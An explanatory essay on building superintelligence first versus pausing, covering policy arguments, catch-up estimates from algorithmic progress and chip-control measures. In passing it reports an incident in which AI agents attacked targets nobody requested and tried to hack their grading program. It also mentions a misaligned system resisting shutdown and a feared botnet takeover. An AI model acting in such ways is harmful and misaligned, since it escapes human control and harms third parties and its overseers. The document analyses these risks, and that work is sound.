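# Building superintelligence first under chosen overseers, or pausing: how to judge between them

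## The two options and where the dispute stands

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. As of December 2026, nobody has built it, but several companies are trying. Much of the AI policy debate is now about whether anyone should build it and, if so, who.

That argument rests on two dangers. One is misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. This is mostly a nuisance in a chatbot, but a superintelligence with the wrong aims might be impossible to switch off. The other is a power seizure, where a small group uses AI to take or keep control of a state or the world without lawful consent. This requires no malfunction, since the AI only has to do what its owners ask.

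Some people conclude that there should be a pause, which is a halt to the development of more capable AI by one developer, one country or the whole world, for a fixed or open-ended period. Others think a pause cannot last and favour a vetted-group build, in which a selected group builds superintelligence before anyone else, under chosen overseers. The overseers have authority to inspect the project, stop it and decide how its AI is used, and they need not be its builders. Pacing, which is easy to mistake for a pause, means slowing capability gains without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Most of the industry's leaders currently say they want pacing.

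### The case for building first

Supporters of a vetted-group build rarely set their argument out in full, but it comes to something like this:

1. It is possible to build superintelligence.
2. The means to build it spread. Chips get better, methods need less computing and data pile up, so more and more actors can afford to try.
3. A pause therefore ends. Sooner or later somebody who never agreed to it, or who has stopped honouring it, gets there anyway.
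4. Whoever builds superintelligence first shapes what follows.
5. So a careful group should be first.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the best short version of the case for building. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, it calls its work "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

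Hardly anyone disputes that superintelligence is possible, and people who want to ban it do so because they think somebody could build it. The claim that a pause would not last is more contentious, and it can rest on economic or political grounds. The economic argument is that a pause might hold for years, then fail because a small actor can suddenly afford what only the largest actors could before. The political argument is that a pause would never start. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa made the political argument in June, in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. He called a pause "literally impossible" and said that, leaving China aside, Elon Musk would never slow down.

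Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He adds that well-made AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that somebody else has made carelessly or uses maliciously. If he is right, it matters a great deal who builds superintelligence first.

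The conclusion holds only if someone can tell which group is careful, that group is far enough ahead to make use of its care, and care is enough. The argument also leaves out how long a pause would last, which matters because a forty-year pause would leave decades for safety research and one that ended next spring would leave almost no time.

### The case against

The opposing argument, in the same form:

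1. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence reliably pursue the aims its developers intended.
2. If the first one is misaligned, the good character of its builders is no protection.
3. If it is not misaligned, its builders and overseers hold a power that no court, rival or electorate may be able to check.
4. Nobody can reliably choose or inspect such a group, and money and politics will change it after the choice.
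5. So nobody should build superintelligence, the chosen group included, while these problems remain unsolved.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, states his core point in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026): "If you are helping build something that might kill everyone, maybe stop doing that." He places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry on. He respects people who think alignment (getting an AI to pursue the intended aims) is close to hopeless when developers are racing, but he is not fully convinced and does not claim to be certain that the careful builders would fail.

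One can reject the vetted group without taking a view on how hard alignment is. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to the reasoning "we are the good guys, so we should hurry", because other groups can have equally good grounds for thinking the same of themselves. He compares an openly jingoistic version of the plan with a thoughtful and reluctant one and concludes that the two are the same in practice. He tests the reasoning by asking whether the world would be better if everybody behaved that way.

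In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks that the harm from regulating AI too much is minuscule compared with the harm from regulating it too little, and therefore that stopping soon matters far more than stopping by exactly the right amount.

The case for pausing also has a gap, because it assumes that a halt could last long enough for someone to solve the problems on the list. If it could not, a call to pause that only conscientious people obeyed would leave everyone else to build superintelligence. The argument for building first began with that worry, which also explains why some people want both a general pause and a careful builder ready in case the pause fails.

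### Three sizes of pause

The smallest pause is a single company stopping. Geoffrey Irving (2026) argued for a conditional version in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* on 3 November. A leading company would announce that it had stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. It would define the pause around its own teams and projects, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals. Staff would move to alignment and product work. If no other company followed, training would resume.

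A stricter version has no such exit. The blogger Scott Alexander, who opposes it, named it SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness") in the autumn of 2026. As he defines it, safety-minded companies should stop whether or not their rivals do, safety-minded employees should quit, and safety-minded countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if other countries keep racing.

The next broader proposal is a national ban. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, would permanently ban artificial superintelligence in the United States and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Perrigo (2026) reported earlier that month, in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, that Britain has a bill too.

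The largest is a global treaty, and its clearest recent supporter is again Alexander. In a reply to Buterin, quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), he writes that his "first-choice solution" is for everyone, including governments, to agree on a mutual pause. He calls this Plan A, a label that also covers the proposal *AI 2040: Plan A*.

The strength of an objection to "a pause" depends on which kind of pause is meant. The objection that rivals will catch up is serious when one company stops alone, and it has some force against a national ban. It would have little force against a treaty that covered every capable country, where the difficulty is getting countries to sign and detecting cheating. Anthropic uses the objection to stopping alone in the third version of its safety policy. It explains its departure from earlier, more absolute commitments by citing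 a collective action problem, in which the overall risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do and one company's restraint cannot determine the outcome.

### Three kinds of vetted group

A vetted group may also be a company, a national project or an international body.

Alexander's fallback if a mutual pause fails, which he calls Plan C, is the company version. In Buterin's summary, the companies that take alignment seriously race ahead and widen their lead time over the next developer. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree a pause among themselves and put everything into making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before the less careful companies catch up. Alexander supports this plan reluctantly and accepts that the companies might not manage to agree.

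In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) interprets Anthropic as following such a plan. On this reading, the company is racing to build the most capable AI it believes it can control. It will then use its lead to do alignment research, and finally push on to superintelligence and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive move that secures the future against dangerous AI. CA23 thinks the strategy is deeply flawed, but opens with arguments in its favour, including that very few other plans for lasting safety have been worked out in any detail.

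Amodei rejects at least part of that description. He calls Anthropic's approach a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that responsible practices are workable and rivals copy them to win recruits and customers. He writes that this is not a race to finish safe AI before somebody else finishes the unsafe kind. Although he rejects a race against careless companies, he supports something rather like one against authoritarian governments, which he says in the same essay must not build AI first. He also acknowledges that being ahead makes his approach work better but speeds up the field.

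Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a national project in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that no startup could handle superintelligence and that the US government would have to take charge of building it. In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed MAGIC, a multinational consortium that would have the sole right to build advanced AI.

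Who builds superintelligence largely determines who could oversee it. A company answers to its board, its investors and any outside inspectors it lets in. A national project answers to a government and is therefore subject to one country's politics. An international body answers to its member states, which have to agree before anyone can stop the project.

### Where things stand in December 2026

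On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number of signers later reached 1,386. They include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence. The signers write that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist, so the signers ask the US government to support an international effort to build them.

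The signers' request is modest. Stan (2026) points out in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they do not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. They want the option to do so later. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. The signers' personal comments beside it express a wide range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" that the world must coordinate to slow, while another signer warns that a bad implementation could make things worse.

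Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he says two things had changed his mind about speed. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been doing much more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within a year, and perhaps within six months, a similar swarm could seize control of the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

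He proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
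3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows.

None of this halts the training of models, and Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting. He also defends not having wanted a slowdown in 2023, when an open letter called for one. He argues that the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says current models are far more informative, so extra time would now be worthwhile. He thinks another year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

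Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman both responded favourably to the plan, as Dave Karpf (2026) noted a few days later in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf himself objected that the companies should not be policing themselves, least of all under the guidance of the man whose company was winning. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed with the plan, and Washington called it a hoax, according to Michael Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

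In the sequel, published on 30 November, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons in a parenthesis: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He then proposes legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and capability thresholds that a company may cross only with matching gains in safety and security. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence had already recommended a similar form of embedded evaluators.

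The speed limit, which is the new idea, would bar a company for perhaps 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic is adopting a 14-day version on its own as an experiment, and has delayed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to pressure from investors and competition. The limit is a fairly gentle form of pacing because it applies only to the newest model and only to capability research, so older models can keep helping to build its successor.

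Others want governments to prohibit superintelligence instead. On 23 September, the day of Sanders's bill, Andrea Miotti (2026) urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti, who co-authored the MAGIC proposal three years earlier, leads the campaign group ControlAI. On its web page *Superintelligent AI*, the group compares the extinction risk from AI to that from nuclear war and says that prohibiting the development of superintelligence can prevent the risk from AI.

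World leaders took up the subject at the United Nations the same week, but did not satisfy the campaigners. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the 2023 letter, welcomed the leaders' calls for pacing and coordination but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions. Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies*, his colleague Mark Brakel (2026) responded to a joint statement by heads of state by demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

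Amodei's 14-day wait did not narrow the disagreement. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared the September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver should stop. After the sequel, he changed the 50 to 85. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days.

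## How long a pause holds as hardware, algorithms and data improve

The economic argument against a pause depends on how fast the cost of building AI falls. Researchers' estimates of this rate differ by more than a factor of ten, but they are still good enough to distinguish a pause that would last months from one that would last years.

### The access effect and the performance effect

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe AI development as converting money into compute, then compute into performance. Compute here means the chips and the operations they perform to train a model. The price of hardware determines how many operations a developer gets for *i* dollars, written *b* = *h*(*i*). The quality of the developer's algorithms determines how well a model trained with that many operations performs, written *p* = *a*(*b*).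 Performance is therefore *p* = *a*(*h*(*i*)), provided there is enough training data.

Over time, a dollar buys more computing power, and less computing power is needed to reach the same AI performance. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar bought in AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

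As chips and algorithms improve, a developer with a fixed budget can build a better model each year. This rise in the performance that a given budget buys is called the performance effect. The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls, which lets more actors reach it. This is called the access effect. On a graph of performance against spending, the whole curve moves up and to the left, and the performance effect is the upward shift at a given budget, while the access effect is the leftward shift at a given level of performance.

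Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. At first none of them can train a model with "Capability X". One round of improvement brings it within the large investor's reach, a second within the company's, and a third within the individual's. By then the large investor can train a much more capable model. Dangerous capabilities therefore spread, but the biggest spender reaches each one first and has some time to prepare, perhaps by using its better model to fix security holes before others can exploit them with weaker models.

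They adapted both effects from Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), who had worked them out for data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*. Using an algorithm that learns more from each example is equivalent to having more examples, either a fixed extra number or a fixed multiple of what one already has. Tucker and colleagues found that this helps firms with little data reach any given level of performance sooner, but doesn't always help them catch up. A large firm may profit more from the same improvement because it has more customers, or because it alone crosses the threshold at which a product such as a self-driving car becomes usable. Small firms do best when performance has a ceiling, because the leader reaches it first and the others can then close the gap.

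A pause is an artificial ceiling. The paused leader gives up its performance effect, while the access effect continues for everyone outside the pause. The model is reassuring because the biggest and most closely watched spender meets each danger first, but that stops being true once an outsider catches up with the paused leader. Unlike a natural ceiling, a pause does not stop the outsider from going past that level.

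### The catch-up calculation

In the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calculates how long it would take to catch up. He takes his rate of algorithmic progress from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months.

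If the leader pauses and an outsider has a tenth of its compute, the outsider catches up once algorithms are ten times as efficient. That requires the compute needed for a given result to halve 3.3 times, which takes about 27 months at eight months per halving. An outsider with a hundredth of the compute needs 6.6 halvings, or about 53 months. In general, the time is the halving time multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two compute budgets. A large lead in compute therefore extends a pause less than one might expect, since each further tenfold reduction in the outsider's compute adds only about 27 months.

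Carlsmith's calculation leaves out hardware improvements. If the outsider has a fixed budget and keeps buying new chips whose price-performance doubles every 24 months, the algorithmic and hardware rates add (1/8 + 1/24 = 1/6), and the combined halving time is 6 months. But he expects algorithmic progress to slow if a pause greatly reduces capabilities research and the compute available for experiments. A threefold slowdown would lengthen the algorithmic halving time from 8 months to 24.

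| Assumption | Halving time (months) | Outsider with 10% of the compute draws level after | Outsider with 1% draws level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms only, central estimate | 8 | 27 months | 53 months |
| Algorithms only, fast end | 5 | 17 months | 33 months |
| Algorithms only, slow end | 14 | 47 months | 93 months |
| Central estimate plus better hardware | 6 | 20 months | 40 months |
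| Algorithms slowed threefold, no better hardware | 24 | 80 months | 159 months |
| Algorithms slowed threefold, plus better hardware | 12 | 40 months | 80 months |

An outsider with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore take somewhere between one and a half and seven years to reach the level at which the leader stopped. That level may not be dangerous. If the leader's best model when it stops has used only a tenth of the compute that a dangerous one would need with the same algorithms, the outsider has to make up that factor of ten as well, which adds 27 months on the central estimate.

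The longer times in the table depend on the outsider's budget staying fixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. An outsider that kept up this growth during somebody else's pause, with algorithms improving at the 2024 rate, would increase its effective compute about fourteenfold a year. Starting from a tenth of the leader's compute, it would catch up in about ten months. So the longer times apply only to a pause that covers everyone except actors stuck with small budgets. They are of little use for judging a pause by one company alone, since its closest rivals may have as much compute as it does.

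### Newer estimates are mostly faster

The 8-month figure covers only pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns by predicting text. Its data end in 2023, before developers began training "reasoning" models to work through a problem at length before answering. Halving every 8 months is roughly a threefold improvement each year, and several later estimates of the yearly rate are higher.

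*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given point on that scale fell by a factor of six each year. This estimate depends on how much capability a model gains from extra compute alone, and there was enough data to measure that for only three families of models, all made by Meta. The estimates for the separate families, including their error bars, range from no improvement to a factor of fifty each year.

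Anson Ho, the lead author of both papers, reviewed the evidence again in February 2026 in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. His best guess, including training after pre-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He admits that the number might change from one day to the next. At tenfold a year, the outsider with 10% of the compute catches up in one year and the one with 1% in two.

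The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI favours an international halt to advanced AI, so a very fast rate doesn't help its case. Among models released between 2023 and 2025, Scher selected those that had reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and fitted a trend line to them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median across levels, and nearly 60-fold by a weighted average. At the 60-fold rate, an outsider with a tenth of the compute would catch up in seven months. Overall, Scher expected a 20-fold improvement over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

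The method is fragile, giving about twofold a year at one level of capability and 30,000-fold at another. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suspected that the result was driven by two models that had used a lot of compute to make up for poor algorithms. Scher removed them and got 44-fold and 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the point. The critic still thought the figure too high, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks and because reasoning models need less training compute by using more when they run. But he agreed that threefold was too low for catching up, and his own forecast implied roughly a 13-fold fall over the next year.

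Some recent estimates are still close to Ho's original 8 months. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists that figure alongside a 2025 guess by Amodei of about fourfold a year and an estimate of about threefold a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The threefold estimate comes from the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

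Much of the spread in estimates comes from people measuring different things. Scher separates catching up to a level somebody has already reached from improving algorithms at the frontier. Catching up can be quicker because a follower can copy published methods, train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), and know that the goal is achievable. Epoch AI's review gives an early example in which distillation kept 97% of a model's capabilities for about 3% of the original training compute. According to the same review, distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level but doesn't give access to a higher one. The fastest estimates therefore describe how soon an outsider could match a paused leader. They should not be used to predict how soon an outsider would build something that nobody has built before, which is what a pause on superintelligence is meant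 to prevent.

### Whether algorithms improve without more compute

The rate used in all these calculations was measured while the industry's compute was growing several-fold a year. It may not apply to an outsider with little compute once the largest training runs have stopped.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated where the measured gains came from. Ho's 2024 data implied that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed innovations from a small modern language model and measured how much extra compute it needed. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and adding published estimates for those they could not test brought the total to less than 100-fold.

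They then trained models of increasing size in two designs, the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, and the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was about 8 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding level. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2023, they could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, two changes whose benefit depends on scale. For very small training runs, they estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress could be worth only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of hardware progress at one doubling every two years.

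If this is right, it helps a pause in two ways. First, an outsider with 1% of the compute gets less out of modern algorithms than the leader does. Second, part of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas was the same few ideas yielding larger gains as training runs grew, which would stop if the runs stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* draws the second conclusion, that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without more compute. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* has since estimated algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed. At that rate, the outsider with 10% of the compute needs almost five years, and the one with 1% needs almost ten. That is a little more than a twofold slowdown from the 8-month figure, so the threefold slowdown in the table is somewhat generous but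 plausible.

However, the experiments were tiny. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Ho complains of a "heroic" extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out most of what developers now do after pre-training.

However, Peter Barnett, who also works at MIRI, concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His paper *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute researchers used to develop each one. About half would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, the standard AI chip of a few years ago. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a similar argument from the success of DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developers worked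 with restricted hardware.

These findings conflict less than they seem. Barnett counts innovations, while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one contributed. The transformer contributed the most in their accounts of the gains, and Barnett estimates that its inventors needed one machine with eight chips much weaker than H100s. A strict cap on compute would not have stopped them from inventing it, though it might well have stopped anyone from noticing how good it was. Barnett's figures also leave out failed experiments and later tests at scale, and the compute behind a typical innovation was growing about two and a half times a year. He calculated that if this growth continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s. A cap would therefore restrict innovation more now than his historical count suggests.

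In August, Barnett (2026) argued in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably have to restrict AI research itself to hold AI back for more than a few months. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition controlling only compute could be reasonably confident of sustaining a pause for at least a few years, though he calls algorithmic progress a potentially fatal barrier to a pause of decades. The rate of algorithmic progress explains much of this difference. Suppose an agreement caps training runs at a tenth of the compute a dangerous model would need. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the cap is safe for about two years. If they improve sixtyfold, the top of the range Barnett cites, it is safe for seven months. Carlsmith also assumes that the coalition would keep lowering its cap as algorithms improve.

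### Better data and automated research

Ho suspects that much of this "algorithmic progress" is misnamed, because most of it may come from better data. Developers used to train on raw web text. They now filter it heavily, generate more with existing models, and buy practice tasks from specialist companies. The largest developers spend billions of dollars on these tasks. Ho notes that models improved over the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

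A pause on training would do little to stop data from improving. Outsiders can keep collecting and cleaning data on ordinary computers, and they can generate more with any model still in service. If a paused company keeps selling access to its best model, outsiders can train their own models on that model's outputs. This helps them approach the frontier faster than Gundlach's 1.6-fold rate implies, since he holds data fixed.

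AI that does AI research could make a pause hold for much less time. If it made algorithms improve three times as fast as the 8-month rate, the outsider with 10% of the compute would catch up in about nine months and the outsider with 1% in under eighteen. Amodei said in September that AI was already doing much more of the work of building its successors, which suggests that some speed-up is under way. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* provides limited outside evidence of this. It reports that the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged very demanding pieces of code rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026.

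Whether this turns into runaway improvement depends on how much further progress each round of research produces. In the usual model, progress accelerates if doubling the total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of the software, and otherwise it slows down. Some existing estimates are above that threshold and others are below it. Ho thinks they need two corrections. Software has been improving faster than they assumed, which makes runaway improvement more likely, but some of that improvement came from larger training runs rather than research, which makes it less likely. On balance he has become more sceptical, though he still thinks there is about a 15% chance that software efficiency will rise 100,000-fold within a year. In that case, even an outsider with 1% of the compute would catch up in less than five months. Progress would also be slowed by the need for millions of virtual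 researchers to divide up their work and combine the results, according to Phil Trammell's July report for Epoch AI.

These limits affect an outsider more than a leading company, because an outsider has fewer chips to run virtual researchers and test their ideas. But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Barnett writes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The world's capacity to run AI agents is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in November that it had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

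This makes the timing of a pause very important. If it begins before AI can do research, outsiders have to rely on human researchers, and Barnett thinks relatively few people can advance the frontier. If it begins afterwards and an outsider has a model that can do research, the shortage of people no longer holds that outsider back. In that case, estimates of how long a pause would hold are probably too long if they are based on the rates measured up to 2025.

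### What the open-weight lag measures

The most direct evidence of how fast capabilities spread comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anybody can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

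If one company paused alone, the pause would hold for about three months, and possibly less. Its strongest rivals are other closed developers, which are even closer behind than the makers of open models. By Ho and colleagues' measure, the ten best models in late 2025 were all within about four months' progress of one another. The makers of open models have stayed about three months behind while the leaders kept advancing; Epoch AI estimates that spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI. If one leader stopped, they would catch up with it in roughly three months. A conditional pause of the kind Irving proposes would therefore need an answer from the other companies within a few months.

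The lag between the leading models and the best open ones is a much weaker guide to how long a pause would hold if the pause covered every large developer. The companies behind the best open models are large developers, so an agreement that included China and the United States would stop them too. Developers outside the agreement would have far less compute. The lag also reflects the help that followers get from leaders during a race, when they can distill the leaders' models, copy their methods and learn from them that something works. Once the leaders stopped, followers would have no such help in going beyond the level the leaders had reached.

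The three-month figure can also understate the gap. Raschka compares public models, and the leading companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the true gap is wider than three months. Followers may also do better on benchmarks than in real work, which would fit the longer lag in cybersecurity.

Open weights give an outsider with almost no compute a better starting point for catching up. On the first day of a pause, it can download a model a few months behind the best public one, and its small budget slows only its progress from there. Pilz and colleagues point out that nobody can take back released weights. If somebody released the weights of a model capable of automating research before a pause began, the pause would therefore offer much less protection.

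### The overhang argument

The overhang argument is about the risk when a pause ends, rather than the risk that someone outside it keeps building. An overhang is unused hardware or methods that build up during the pause and allow a sudden jump. Factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas, so the first company to restart could advance several generations at once. It would skip intermediate systems that safety researchers might have learned from, and Carlsmith fears it could release the built-up progress into a society that has not adapted to it.

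With the combined halving time of 6 months, a given budget would buy roughly 64 times as much effective compute after a three-year pause. Effective compute at the frontier normally grows about fourteenfold a year, counting both larger training runs and better algorithms, so a 64-fold jump is about 19 months of normal progress arriving at once. If the pause slowed algorithmic progress threefold, the jump would be eightfold, or about nine months of normal progress. A company that had also saved money during the pause could jump further.

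One reply is that even then the world would be no further along than if nobody had paused. Three years without a pause, at fourteenfold growth a year, would have multiplied the frontier's effective compute nearly 3,000 times. An overhang makes progress more abrupt, but it does not cancel the delay. A sudden jump of 19 months' progress may be quite tolerable if people used the three years to learn how to make the next generation safe, but if they only waited, the pause would have made a gradual danger sudden.

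Another reply is that a pause does not have to end all at once. Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged, and would prefer restraints that continue to apply at each new level of capability. Governments could then let developers use the stored-up compute gradually. This works if the pause ends by agreement, but not if it collapses, because whoever breaks it first gains the whole jump in capability, and the incentive to break it grows every month. Limits on chip production or research would keep the overhang smaller, if governments could enforce them.

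The scale experiments suggest that fewer methods would accumulate during a pause, because researchers without large training runs make slower progress. But Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse than existing ones in small experiments and better in large ones. Researchers could invent several of these during a pause and discard them, or keep them without knowing that they do better at large scale. Nobody could measure that part of the overhang until somebody trained a large model again, which is a good reason to make the first training runs after a pause only slightly larger than the last ones before it.

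## What could make a pause last, and whether it could last too long

Outsiders catch up with a paused leader because chips get cheaper and methods improve, and governments can slow both. Their options range from guarding a handful of chip factories to banning research on certain topics. Broader measures could make a pause last longer, but they cost more, and some involve monitoring many more people.

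### Five measures, from the narrowest to the widest

The narrowest measure is to control where new AI chips go. Few companies design them (such as Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China), and few can manufacture them (TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China). In one such scheme, which Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), governments would order these firms to supply only licensed customers and put auditors in the factories to check compliance. That would stop a newcomer from assembling a large cluster. Cheating would show up as a mismatch between the chips that left a factory and the chips that licensed buyers could account for. The surveillance would cover corporate order books, and most people would never notice it.

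American export controls are a rough trial of this measure, and many chips have been smuggled past them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought into China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total computing power. However, only the American government was trying to stop the trade. Smuggling on that scale would be much harder if both governments were trying to stop it and neither was only pretending to.

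Controls on new chips don't cover the millions already sold. To cover those, governments would have to register data centres and send in inspectors. The biggest sites are easy to find because each uses as much electricity as a power station produces, and smaller ones leave traces in sales records. Inspectors would then need to know what the chips are doing, especially whether they are training a new model or running an old one. A United Nations (2025) brief on verifying frontier AI describes compute as one of the most promising things to monitor, either by controlling the movement of chips or by redesigning them to help enforce the rules.

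Until such chips exist, inspectors would depend heavily on records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job its chips run, with the hours, user, model and purpose, and publish the share of computing that goes to improving capabilities. In their example, pacing cuts that share from 66% to 20%. They concede that a company under strong pressure to cheat could defeat the basic version, but think extra auditing could hold the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough for checking a slowdown but much less reassuring under a ban, because 6% of a leading company's chips could train a very large model.

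Inspection also works better for buildings than for mobile devices. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) outlines workable ways to verify AI agreements, but expects severe political difficulty with detailed rules for mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. This difficulty matters less for a pause on superintelligence than for most AI treaties, because nobody will train a superintelligence on a mobile device.

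Once inspectors can see what the chips are doing, governments can cap the number of operations in any one training run, so that developers can't simply use more compute. Signs of a violation would be a long job spread over many chips, or a model too capable for the compute its developers had declared. Because algorithms improve, governments have to keep lowering the cap, and each time they do, smaller machines can exceed it. A cap that affects a few companies at first would eventually affect universities and small businesses.

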